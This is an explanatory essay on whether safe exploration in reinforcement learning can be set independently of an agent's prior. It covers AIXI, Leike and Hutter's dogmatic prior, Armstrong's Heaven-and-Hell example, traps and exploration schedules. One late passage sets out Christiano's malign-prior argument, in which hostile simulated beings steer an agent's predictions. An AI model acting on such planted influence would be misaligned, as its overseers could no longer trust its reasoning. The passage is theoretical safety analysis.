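# Does safe exploration in reinforcement learning depend on the agent's prior beliefs?

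## What would a minimum safe exploration rate be?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot in a warehouse or a purely mathematical object. It starts without knowing how its surroundings work, receives a number after each action that measures how well it is doing, and uses those numbers to learn what to do. It can learn some of what it needs to know only by trying things, and outside a game some of those things do damage that can't be undone. A designer would therefore like to know how much exploration is enough, how much is too much, and whether the same amount suits every agent, whatever it believes at the start.

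### The loop, and a choice of restaurants

In the standard set-up, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. Leike's doctoral thesis on agents in almost arbitrary environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

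Rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, so theorists usually discount later rewards, which means giving them less weight. The most common scheme multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number a little below 1. The value of a policy is its expected weighted sum of future rewards. Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, and theorists call such a span the effective horizon.

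The horizon matters because knowledge pays only while there is time left to use it. Take a diner with *N* evenings left in a town. The restaurant she knows is worth 0.6 a meal. A new one is worth either 0.9 every time or 0.2 every time, and a single visit will settle which. She gives the good case a probability of *p*. If *p* is 0.1, the first meal at the new place is worth 0.27 on average, which is much worse than 0.6. Going back to the known restaurant is exploitation. Exploration is taking an action for what it may teach when another action looks better on present beliefs about the reward alone. If she tries the new place once and returns to the old one when the food is bad, her expected gain over never trying is

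0.3*pN* − 0.4(1 − *p*).

This is positive once she has more than 12 evenings left if *p* = 0.1, or more than 132 if *p* = 0.01. So two diners with these different values of *p*, each with 50 evenings left and facing the same door, should act differently, though neither has made an error of reasoning.

Suppose there is also a probability *q* that the new restaurant will poison her so badly that she never enjoys a meal again. She would then lose 0.6*N*, a loss that grows with the length of her stay, as the possible gain does. If *q* is at least half of *p*, no stay is long enough to justify trying the restaurant.

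### Beliefs, and what data can do to them

The numbers *p* and *q* form a very simple prior. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to possible environments before it has any data. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives more than zero probability, and the probability it gives to each one is that environment's prior weight. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the rule for updating these weights. After each observation and reward, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, divided by the probability that the whole weighted mixture gave to it.

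Suppose, a little more realistically, that a good restaurant serves a good meal nine times in ten and a bad restaurant does so three times in ten. The diner starts with a weight of 0.1 on "good". The mixture gives a good meal a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. If she gets a good meal, the weight on "good" rises to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.36 = 0.25.

Bayesian updating cannot raise a hypothesis's weight from zero, so theorists in this area normally assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Updating also cannot change the relative weights of two hypotheses that disagree only about actions the agent never takes, because both predict everything the agent sees equally well. Similarly, a diner who never tries a new restaurant will keep her first opinion of it. Leike proves more generally that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows but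 need not learn the value of the actions it passes over, which is the reason to want a minimum amount of exploration.

The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward under the agent's own prior. It has no separate setting for exploration. The diner with *p* = 0.1 and 50 evenings left follows it when she tries the new place, because the expected reward already includes the value of what she may learn from the visit. Under a different prior, the Bayes-optimal choice could be to stay away.

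### AIXI, a model of a very general agent

An agent meant to cope with any environment needs a prior over all of them. The usual candidate is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the common version, the weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and ten extra bits of program divide the weight by 1,024.

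AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior. No computer can run it, since no program can compute *K* in general. *AIXIjs*, a web demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, presents it as an attempt to describe rational behaviour for an agent that assumes very little about its environment and has unlimited computing power. These two features also make it useful to theorists. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and can get from any situation to any other, but AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds where neither holds. Because AIXI has unlimited computing power, any failure to explore well must have another cause, such as the prior. Leike recommends reading AIXI as a description of a very capable agent that leaves out the engineering, and warns against treating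 it as a plan for building one.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, describes how AIXI explores. Early on, AIXI is uncertain about nearly everything, so actions that reduce useful uncertainty have high expected reward and it takes them. It stops exploring once it is sure enough. The report describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same universal prior, though others may well do better in a particular environment.

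That qualification matters because there is no single universal prior, since the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, changing the language shifts the error bounds by only a constant. An agent that acts has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

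### Traps, and two ways to keep score

A trap is a situation with permanently low reward from which the agent cannot recover. The simplest example, which Leike takes from Hutter, has two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell") and action β leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). In the other, the effects of the actions are swapped. The agent can only learn which environment it is in by acting, and after that it cannot change the outcome.

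A recoverable environment has no traps, so the agent can eventually make up for any mistake. Most video games are recoverable because a player who loses can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot. Leike's formal test compares two agents that both act optimally from step *t* onwards. Before *t*, one acted optimally and the other acted as badly as it could. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards approaches zero as *t* grows.

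Regret is how much less reward an agent has earned than a reference policy would have, here the best policy for the true environment. Its growth usually matters most. An agent with a regret of 1,000 after a million steps has lost an average of a thousandth of a unit per step, and if that average keeps falling towards zero, the agent is learning. In the heaven-and-hell pair, the average may not fall. An agent whose first action is always α has a regret of 0 after *m* steps in one environment and *m* in the other. Choosing the first action by coin toss doesn't solve this, because the expected regret is then *m*/2 in each environment.

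Asymptotic optimality is a more forgiving standard. It requires that the agent, in the limit, act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Several versions exist, which differ in whether the shortfall itself must vanish or only its average over time. An agent in hell meets the standard because nothing it could do there would earn more than it is getting. Asymptotic optimality therefore tests whether an agent has got rid of the false beliefs that still reduce its reward. Unlike regret, it does not penalize the agent for having ruined itself along the way.

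### Three things called an exploration rate

People use "exploration rate" for at least three different quantities, and a minimum on one of them is not a minimum on the others.

The most familiar minimum exploration rate is a fixed chance of a random action. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε = 0.1, it acts randomly about 100 times in every thousand steps. Aslanides and colleagues observed in 2017 that, with few exceptions, the best systems of the time had not moved past this rule. The rule sets how often the agent deviates but does little to control how far. Suppose there are four actions, and a discovery requires ten particular ones in a row, none of which looks best to the agent. With ε = 0.1, the chance of each is 0.025, and the chance of all ten is about one in 10¹⁶. Leike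 cites the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must pass several obstacles to reach a key before earning any points. DQN, a game-playing program from DeepMind that explored in this way, scored nothing.

The chance of exploring can also fall over time. If it is 1/*t* at step *t*, the agent explores on average about 7.5 times in the first thousand steps and about 14.4 times in the first million. The share of steps spent exploring goes to zero, but the total number still grows without limit. With a schedule of 1/*t*², the expected total over all time is less than two, so the agent eventually stops exploring. In the simplest problems, where the agent chooses among slot machines with fixed odds, the 1/*t* schedule comes close to the best possible long-run performance.

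A third meaning is a lower bound on how often the agent must try each option, for example at least ln *t* times by step *t*, or 7 times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000. The agent can meet this bound without randomness by following a fixed schedule. The bound is also stricter than random exploration in one respect, because an agent that explores at random may avoid a fatal option for a long time by luck, while requiring even one trial of each option forces the agent to take it.

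It is obvious what counts as an option with slot machines, but not in richer environments. Leike gives the example of a long path with a reward at the end. The path may unlock at any time or never, and the agent can find out only by walking it for an entire effective horizon, giving up some reward each time. No finite number of walks is enough, because the path may unlock after the last one. To be asymptotically optimal over a class of environments like this, an agent must explore infinitely often, for a whole horizon each time. A lower bound on exploration must therefore count sustained courses of action as options, rather than single steps.

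Exploration can be measured without counting steps. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a quantity that tracks how thoroughly an agent has explored its class of environments, taking into account the rewards at stake, and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality. The measure depends on the class of environments, so someone still has to specify which environments are possible.

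### One floor for every prior?

Call any such minimum a floor, whether it is a fixed chance, a schedule or a count. The agent follows its Bayes-optimal policy except where the floor makes it explore. The floor has to be high enough to correct false beliefs that the agent would otherwise never test, and low enough to keep it out of traps that it would otherwise have avoided. The question is then this:

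*Is there a single floor, chosen without knowledge of the prior, such that for every prior, and for every environment in the hypothesis class that might be the true one, (a) the agent eventually corrects every false belief that is still costing it reward, and (b) the exploration which the floor forces adds no more than a small, stated amount to the chance of falling into a trap?*

The floor can depend on the number of actions, the discounting and the history so far, but not on the prior weights. The same floor must therefore work for every prior, which is a much stronger requirement than having a suitable floor for each prior. A designer who could choose the floor after seeing the prior might exempt the actions to which the prior assigns a high chance of ruin. The designer would then be relying on the beliefs that the floor was meant to check.

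Requirements (a) and (b) are each easy to meet alone. A minimum exploration rate of zero satisfies (b) because it forces no exploration, but it fails (a) for any agent whose prior keeps it from exploring. A fixed 10 per cent chance of a random action satisfies (a) for slot machines, but it fails (b) wherever one of the actions is fatal.

In 2015, users of the web forum LessWrong discussed a post about Leike and Hutter's result. One wished for a way to establish the minimum exploration rate an agent needs, and another doubted that any such rate could be independent of the prior.

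## What goes wrong when the prior alone sets exploration?

The Bayes-optimal policy sometimes explores too little by itself, so a designer may need to set a floor on exploration. This happens when the agent's beliefs make the one informative test look too dangerous to run. The agent then never runs the test, and nothing corrects its beliefs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with two imaginary worlds in the post discussed on LessWrong in 2015.

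### Heaven and Hell

At each step the agent outputs 0 or 1, and it is sure it is in one of two environments. In both, outputting 0 earns a small reward, ε (unrelated to the ε in the epsilon-greedy rule). In Heaven, outputting 1 earns a reward of 1 each time. In Hell, outputting 1 even once ends all reward forever. The agent in the earlier heaven-and-hell pair had to gamble on its first move. This agent can safely output 0 instead, but the problem is that it may never output 1.

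Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the prior makes Hell 101 times as likely as Heaven, which gives Heaven a probability of 1/102, or about 0.0098. An agent that always outputs 0 earns 0.01 per step in either world. An agent that tries 1 will go on to earn 1 per step if it is in Heaven and nothing if it is in Hell, which averages 0.0098. The safe option wins by a small margin. Putting the experiment off doesn't change the comparison, and neither does the discount rate, since each option has the same expected reward at every step. Armstrong's general condition is that the agent always outputs 0 if P(Hell)/P(Heaven) exceeds 1/ε, which here is 100. (The exact break-even ratio is 99.)

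After outputting 0, the agent receives 0.01. Both hypotheses gave that outcome a probability of 1, so the odds stay at 101 to 1, even after a million steps. If the agent is in Heaven, it has by then collected 10,000 units of reward out of a possible 1,000,000, and it goes on losing 0.99 per step. Outputting 1 once would have shown it which hypothesis was true. The agent's record of predictions doesn't reveal the problem, because it has predicted every reward correctly.

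### A prior that can enforce any policy

Armstrong's agent considers only two worlds. Leike and Hutter proved that the fear of Hell can also control AIXI, even though AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as that policy keeps yielding a little reward.

The construction uses a policy π to enforce, a threshold ε between 0 and 1, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The policy can be anything, however useless, such as one that keeps a robot on its charger forever. The mixture is the average of every environment's predictions, weighted by an ordinary universal prior.

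The proof then uses an environment, ν, that produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities ξ gives them, as long as the agent does what π would do. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward is 0 from then on. Since a computer can run π and check the agent's actions against it, ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, which in this proof also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below.

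The dogmatic prior corresponds to a new mixture, in which ν gets far more weight than it would ordinarily have:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The new mixture is still universal because ξ assigns some weight to every environment, and each environment keeps a fraction ε/2 of that weight.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and call its history *h*. Up to this point ν has copied ξ, so ν(*h*) = ξ(*h*), and the share of belief that goes to ν is

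½ν(*h*) / (½ν(*h*) + (ε/2)ξ(*h*)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels out of the posterior, so with ε = 0.01 the agent starts 99 per cent sure of ν and stays 99 per cent sure after any number of steps along π.

Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps following π, both parts of the mixture predict the same future, so the value is *V*, the expected value of π under ξ from that point on. If the agent deviates, ν contributes nothing. The ordinary part has weight ε/(1 + ε) and a value of at most 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 when ε = 0.01. The action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one whenever *V* is greater than ε.

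The ordinary part of the mixture keeps learning, so the robot gets steadily better at predicting what happens on the charger. But its belief about what lies beyond the charger stays at about 99 to 1 odds.

Leike and Hutter point out that, in a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something on average, however much better another machine is. In a richer environment, it can keep AIXI repeating any loop that yields some reward. The result also applies to any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include environments that react to its actions, provided the prior weights can be set arbitrarily. They note an exception for a standard class of recoverable environments, where an agent whose horizon keeps growing comes to act optimally.

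Their other bad prior, the indifference prior, involves no threat. It is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps and two possible actions. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program must begin with *m* arbitrary bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. All strings of bits are equally likely, so the bit for one step reveals nothing about the next, and either action leads to the same expected future. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behavior, including whether it ever explores, depends on how its designer told it to break ties.

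### Low rewards as a way out

The dogmatic prior stops deterring the agent from deviating once *V* falls below ε, because the agent then risks almost no reward by doing so. An operator might therefore try to get the robot off its charger by withholding its reward.

But the threshold is itself part of the prior and can be arbitrarily small. If ε is one in a million, a single full reward every 100,000 steps averages ten times the threshold, which is enough to keep the agent from exploring. In many important cases, the agent's experience never gets bad enough to make it explore. For example, it will indefinitely keep playing a slot machine that pays 0.3 on average while a neighbouring one pays 0.9.

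The exploration that low rewards produce isn't safe either. An agent that expects 0.001 per step from its present policy will prefer an action that it thinks has a 99 per cent chance of permanent ruin and a 1 per cent chance of full reward, because the expected value of that action is 0.01 per step. It makes the same choice whether the 99 per cent is an accurate estimate or a quirk of the prior. Withholding reward therefore makes the agent less cautious about real traps as well as imaginary ones.

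### Why a predictor recovers

Universal priors depend on the choice of programming language, but this was a fairly minor nuisance before anyone applied them to agents. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard result that, for any two universal machines, the probabilities their priors assign to a string of bits differ by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every string. Theorists have usually concluded that the choice of machine hardly matters, and they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

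A constant factor in the prior does a predictor little harm. In the simplest case, some program generates a sequence of bits, every hypothesis makes definite predictions, and the predictor always bets on the bit with more weight behind it. Each time the bet fails, the new bit rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, which no bit rules out. If that weight is 2⁻ᴷ, the total can halve at most *K* times, so the predictor makes at most *K* errors. In a language where the true program is seven bits longer, the limit rises by seven errors.

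The argument depends on the predictor receiving the next bit whatever it guessed, so that every error is followed by evidence that corrects it. But an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Armstrong's agent is wrong about the action it doesn't take, so it never sees evidence of its mistake. Someone watching another person press the buttons in Heaven would learn the truth at the first 1, even starting from the same odds of 101 to 1.

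Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Switching machines can therefore cause a predictor to make at most seven more errors, but it can make an agent lose nearly all the available reward at every step, forever.

They also describe a case in which the two kinds of task almost coincide. An agent has to guess each bit of a sequence and earns 1 for every correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, and random guessing would do better. For example, the sequence could be all 1s, with π guessing 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. AIXI may be quite certain that the next bit is a 1 and still output 0, because it believes that departing from π will end all later reward.

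AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward. When π is about to guess wrong, the agent expects no reward for following π, so it guesses 1 instead, collects the reward and disproves the threat. This doesn't work in general, because an agent with such a short horizon has no reason to explore and will stay at the slot machine that looks best to it.

A predictor's guarantee can also be weak, because the constant in it can be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence. If the shortest program in the chosen language is longer than the predictor's lifetime, as it is in the language behind the indifference prior, the bound guarantees nothing within that lifetime. Still, a predictor with a poor language recovers if it runs for long enough, whereas a dogmatic agent only loses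 more the longer it runs.

### Failure without a rigged prior

Leike and Hutter constructed both of their priors deliberately, but an earlier result by Laurent Orseau (2010) doesn't depend on a specially constructed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report it in a general form: no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The agent fails to meet even the weak version of the standard, which requires only that the average shortfall vanish, because it eventually stops exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the conjecture that this result contradicted, which was that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment.

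The long path with a reward at its end, which may unlock at any time or never, shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent knows that staying at home yields a reward of 0.5 per step. Walking the path takes ten steps that yield nothing, so each attempt forgoes 5 units of reward. An open path would yield 1 per step from then on, though discounting limits the total value of those rewards. If the path never opens, the agent may still try many times, and failures make it less confident about the next attempt. It must eventually stop, because a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, and walking yields less than staying at home. Suppose its last attempt is at step 40,000.

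In a second world, the path opens at step 40,001. This world is just as computable as the first, since its program needs only one extra number. The agent sees the same things in both worlds before that step, and also afterwards, because it never walks the path again. In the second world it therefore earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have earned 1.

The agent gave up on the path after a long run of failures, as most people would. Unlike in the Hell example, it never expected the path to be dangerous. With a more optimistic prior, the agent would take its last walk later, but in some other environment the path would open just after that walk. So no universal prior, however sensible, can meet requirement (a) of the floor in every environment without added exploration.

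The failure is also much milder than the one a dogmatic prior causes. The agent loses out in a world it had good grounds to think unlikely, whereas a dogmatic agent can lose out in almost any world that contains something better than π. In any case, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can satisfy the strong version of asymptotic optimality, which requires the shortfall itself to vanish.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

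Perhaps the Heaven-and-Hell agent's failure to explore doesn't need fixing. The agent calculates correctly, and a person who was 99 per cent sure that pressing a button would ruin the rest of her life would be right not to press it.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of AIXI, defends the agent in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025). Wyeth finds Leike and Hutter's result natural because the choice of programming language already encodes some knowledge about which things are simple, so a universal prior was never a state of pure ignorance. Wyeth calls declining to explore when the agent judges the risk too high "a reasonable feature not a bug".

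This seems right as a defence of the decision rule, since the agent is Bayes-optimal. But Bayes-optimality takes the prior as given, so it can't justify the prior. The Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence, illustrates this. It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. As Genewein and colleagues explain, the score builds on AIXI's guarantee of optimality. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the same prior guides the agent and weights the environments in the test. If the agent has a dogmatic prior and the test has an ordinary one, the agent's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a suitable prior in the test, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest.

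Another well-known argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal under every universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. For any two policies that act differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then gives the first a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0. The second policy therefore can't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

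Wyeth's second, more practical reply is that AIXI learns correctly about whatever it experiences, so people can correct its misconceptions by supplying the right history as data instead of leaving it to find everything out for itself. In Heaven, an operator who took over the controls and output a single 1 would immediately raise the agent's probability of Heaven from under 1 per cent to certainty.

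However, the operator has to know that the environment is Heaven, since the same demonstration in Hell would make it impossible to achieve anything of value afterwards. Data about one action also may not help the agent predict the results of another. A prior can put most of its weight on an environment that matches the real one in everything an operator would ever demonstrate, but differs in the consequences of some other action. Supplying data can thus replace exploration to the extent that somebody already knows which actions are both safe and worth demonstrating. This requires outside knowledge, which a floor chosen without regard to the prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

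### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

Hell has enormous weight in these examples because a theorist assigned it that weight. A programmer who picked an ordinary language without thinking about hells would probably not get a dogmatic prior for the policy of staying on the charger. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural and that a good definition of "natural" should exclude them, but such a definition is hard to find.

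One suggestion is to accept only languages close to a reference language, meaning that a short program can translate in each direction. This would rule out the indifference prior, where one of the two translations needs as many bits as the agent has steps in its lifetime. It would do much less against the dogmatic prior. Translation in one direction takes −log₂ ε bits, as above. The other direction takes enough bits to describe the reference machine, π and ε, plus a constant, and a policy such as "always output 0" has a very short description. Someone would also still have to choose the reference language.

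The amount of bias needed to stop exploration also varies with the agent's circumstances. In Armstrong's example, the odds on Hell had to be about 100 to 1 because the safe option's reward was only 0.01. If that reward were 0.5, any odds above even would be enough. For the dogmatic prior, a threshold of 0.5 means a weight of two thirds on ν and a translation overhead of one bit. Moderate pessimism about everything else is enough to keep an agent on a fairly good policy permanently, and a prior could be that pessimistic without looking strange.

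Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't produced a universal prior that provably avoids the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers what it calls a partial answer about natural machines, which is that no class of universal machines with desirable properties for induction can allow arbitrary weights. The dogmatic prior was possible because anyone can take a universal prior, give 99.9 per cent of the weight to a favourite environment and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent as before, and the result is still universal. Universality alone doesn't rule out such priors, so a useful notion of naturalness has to restrict the weights. Which restriction would be enough for an agent that acts is still an open question. Wyeth also allows that there may be more to say about which machines are natural.

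Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has also argued that an ordinary universal prior may contain hostile hypotheses that nobody put there. A universal prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so some short programs might simulate entire universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that agents elsewhere rely on a universal prior, and arrange for their own universe to produce data that would steer those agents' predictions. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth calls this plausible but an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

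Wyeth used to be more sceptical. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the earlier view that a universal prior weighs evidence properly, so if it gives such a possibility significant weight, people should too. Wyeth still has some doubts, because nobody has proved a theorem to support the argument, and the agent would have to expect a particular departure from ordinary physics even though different simulators might interfere at different times and in different directions. Wyeth adds that the hypothesis should lose weight as observations accumulate without any interference.

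That last consideration applies to interference that will happen whatever the agent does, but not to a hypothesis like Armstrong's Hell, which predicts disaster only if the agent takes one particular action.

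## What goes wrong when exploration is forced regardless of the prior?

An agent with an unlucky prior may never run the test that would correct that prior, so the obvious remedy is to force it to explore whatever it believes. The simplest way is to have it act at random with a fixed probability. Suppose the agent has ten actions at every step, one of them fatal, and acts at random 1 per cent of the time. It then takes the fatal action by chance with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is about 0.7 per cent. A robot making one decision a second would take less than an hour and a half to reach 5,000 steps.

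Even if the agent knows exactly which action is fatal, forced exploration can still select it, because the choice is random. Lowering the minimum exploration rate only delays this. If the agent acts at random one time in 10,000, and a random action has a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 steps and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500,000.

### Schedules that fade

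A designer might instead reduce exploration over time. If the chance of a random action is 1/*t* at step *t*, the risk of the fatal action falls to 0.1/*t*. The agent then has a 47 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps, 24 per cent for a million and 12 per cent for a billion. That chance halves each time the number of steps grows another thousandfold, so it still tends to zero.

If the agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*², it has an 84 per cent chance of surviving forever. But the chance that it ever explores after step 1,000 is about one in a thousand, so if it still has a false belief about an untried action by then, it will almost certainly keep that belief.

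No schedule lies between these two. Let *pₜ* be the chance of exploring at step *t*, and suppose each exploratory step carries a risk of at least *r*. The chance of surviving *n* steps is then at most

(1 − *rp*₁)(1 − *rp*₂) … (1 − *rpₙ*) ≤ exp(−*r*(*p*₁ + … + *pₙ*)).

If the sum of the *pₜ* is infinite, the agent ends in the trap with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the agent explores only finitely many times, again with probability 1. This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not a published theorem, and it assumes that the risk per exploratory step never falls below *r*. A real agent might learn to recognize danger, but this makes its later experiments safer only if it may exclude actions it suspects are dangerous from the random draw, in which case what it explores depends on its beliefs.

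A limited lifetime doesn't help much either. Suppose the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance that exploration will kill the agent during its life. Since a single random action carries a 10 per cent risk, the designer can let at most one agent in ten explore even once.

Falling into a trap also ends learning. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) examines how an agent should explore a maze when its only aim is to learn the layout. An agent that tries to explore every part will eventually enter a state it can't leave, probably before it has learned the whole maze. Good exploration therefore requires planning which states to avoid and when, and a rule that ignores the agent's beliefs can't do that.

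### Two actions without labels

Choosing experiments more cleverly than at random doesn't remove the difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the heaven-and-hell choice between two unlabelled actions. Any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. No guarantee of high reward is possible without a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort researchers' assumptions into three groups: that the agent can recover from every error, that it has enough prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help.

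*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version in which the agent faces the choice repeatedly. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *b* takes it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. For every algorithm, regret grows linearly with time in at least one of these environments.

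In Kosoy's version, a lucky first move is not enough if there is a floor on exploration. With a 1 per cent chance of a random action at each step, the agent takes the fatal one after 200 steps on average, and over a million steps it loses nearly all the available reward in both environments. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed to keep regret low across broad classes of environments also eventually enter every trap they encounter.

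In Armstrong's pair of worlds, a designer can't raise the chance of correcting the agent's false belief without equally raising the risk of ruin. The two worlds look the same to the agent until it outputs 1, so any exploration rule has the same probability, *c*, of ever making it output 1 in either world. This *c* is the chance that the agent corrects its false belief if it is in Heaven, and the chance that exploration ruins it if it is in Hell. Requirement (a) can be met only if *c* is 1, and requirement (b) only if *c* is close to 0.

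So no single floor can meet both requirements for every prior and every environment in the hypothesis class. A designer might still dismiss this because the two worlds are artificial, and the argument proves only that a floor will do badly in one of them, which might not be the one the agent is in.

### Agents that do well everywhere in the end

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it explores enough to succeed eventually in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated in almost any environment that contains a lasting danger.

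Let the shortfall *dₜ* be the value of the best policy from the agent's position at step *t*, minus the value of the policy it is following. The strong version of asymptotic optimality, as Lattimore and Hutter defined it, requires *dₜ* to tend to zero in every environment in the class. The weak version requires only the average (*d*₁ + … + *dₜ*)/*t* to do so. If the agent or environment is stochastic, the limit must hold with probability 1.

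Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better machine with a probability that approaches 1. A weakly optimal agent only has to choose it on nearly all steps. It could deliberately play the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, because those steps make up a share of all steps that shrinks toward zero.

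Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments applies to agents that never act at random. When such an agent is about to spend a whole effective horizon on an experiment that will fail, it is certain to lose reward, so its shortfall at that moment is large. This shortfall recurs as long as the agent keeps experimenting, but if it stops, it may miss a path that opens after it has given up on it. An agent that decides at random when to explore can avoid this problem, because its chance of exploring at any given moment can tend to zero while the number of experiments grows without limit.

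Planning further ahead can make optimality harder to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter considered an agent whose effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, so that at step *t* it cares about roughly the next *t* steps. To test a path of that length, the agent must explore for a substantial fraction of its current age, and it must do this infinitely often. They proved that no deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal under these conditions.

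For an agent with ordinary discounting, where the horizon is fixed, a weakly optimal policy does exist for deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of all these environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step *n*, it also has a 1/*n* probability of starting a burst of about log *n* random actions. That comes to roughly a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. Because the bursts get longer and never stop coming, any short sequence of actions that would expose an error eventually occurs in one of them.

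Taking single random actions at a rate of 1/*t* is enough to kill the agent when a fatal action is always available, but it doesn't explore such general environments sufficiently. Cohen and colleagues point out that these actions can miss things that become visible only at rare moments. If a door can be opened only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of random actions at those steps is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or just 1 over the agent's entire life. Slowing the decay doesn't solve the problem, because another environment can have a door that can be opened even less often.

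### Three ways to keep exploring

In Thompson sampling, exploration comes from the agent's uncertainty. The agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. The true environment's weight in these beliefs never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy achieves. Environments in which the agent could do better than that keep their weight only until the agent draws them and tests them.

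In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. This is a third version of the standard, which neither implies the weak version nor follows from it. They also showed that the agent fails the strong version, because after drawing a false environment it follows the wrong policy for a whole horizon. They left open whether it meets the weak version, though Cohen and colleagues later said it does.

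They also give an example in which the agent explores too much even without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other hundred pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the agent considers each of the hundred equally likely to be the good one. If the agent discounts the future enough, its best choice given its beliefs is to stay with the first machine, which earns 1 unit less over 100 steps than the best machine would. Thompson sampling never stays with the first machine, because another machine is best in every environment it might draw. It tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and so loses about 50 units. If the losing machines were fatal, the agent would take a 99 per cent chance of dying on its first try to gain an extra 0.01 per step.

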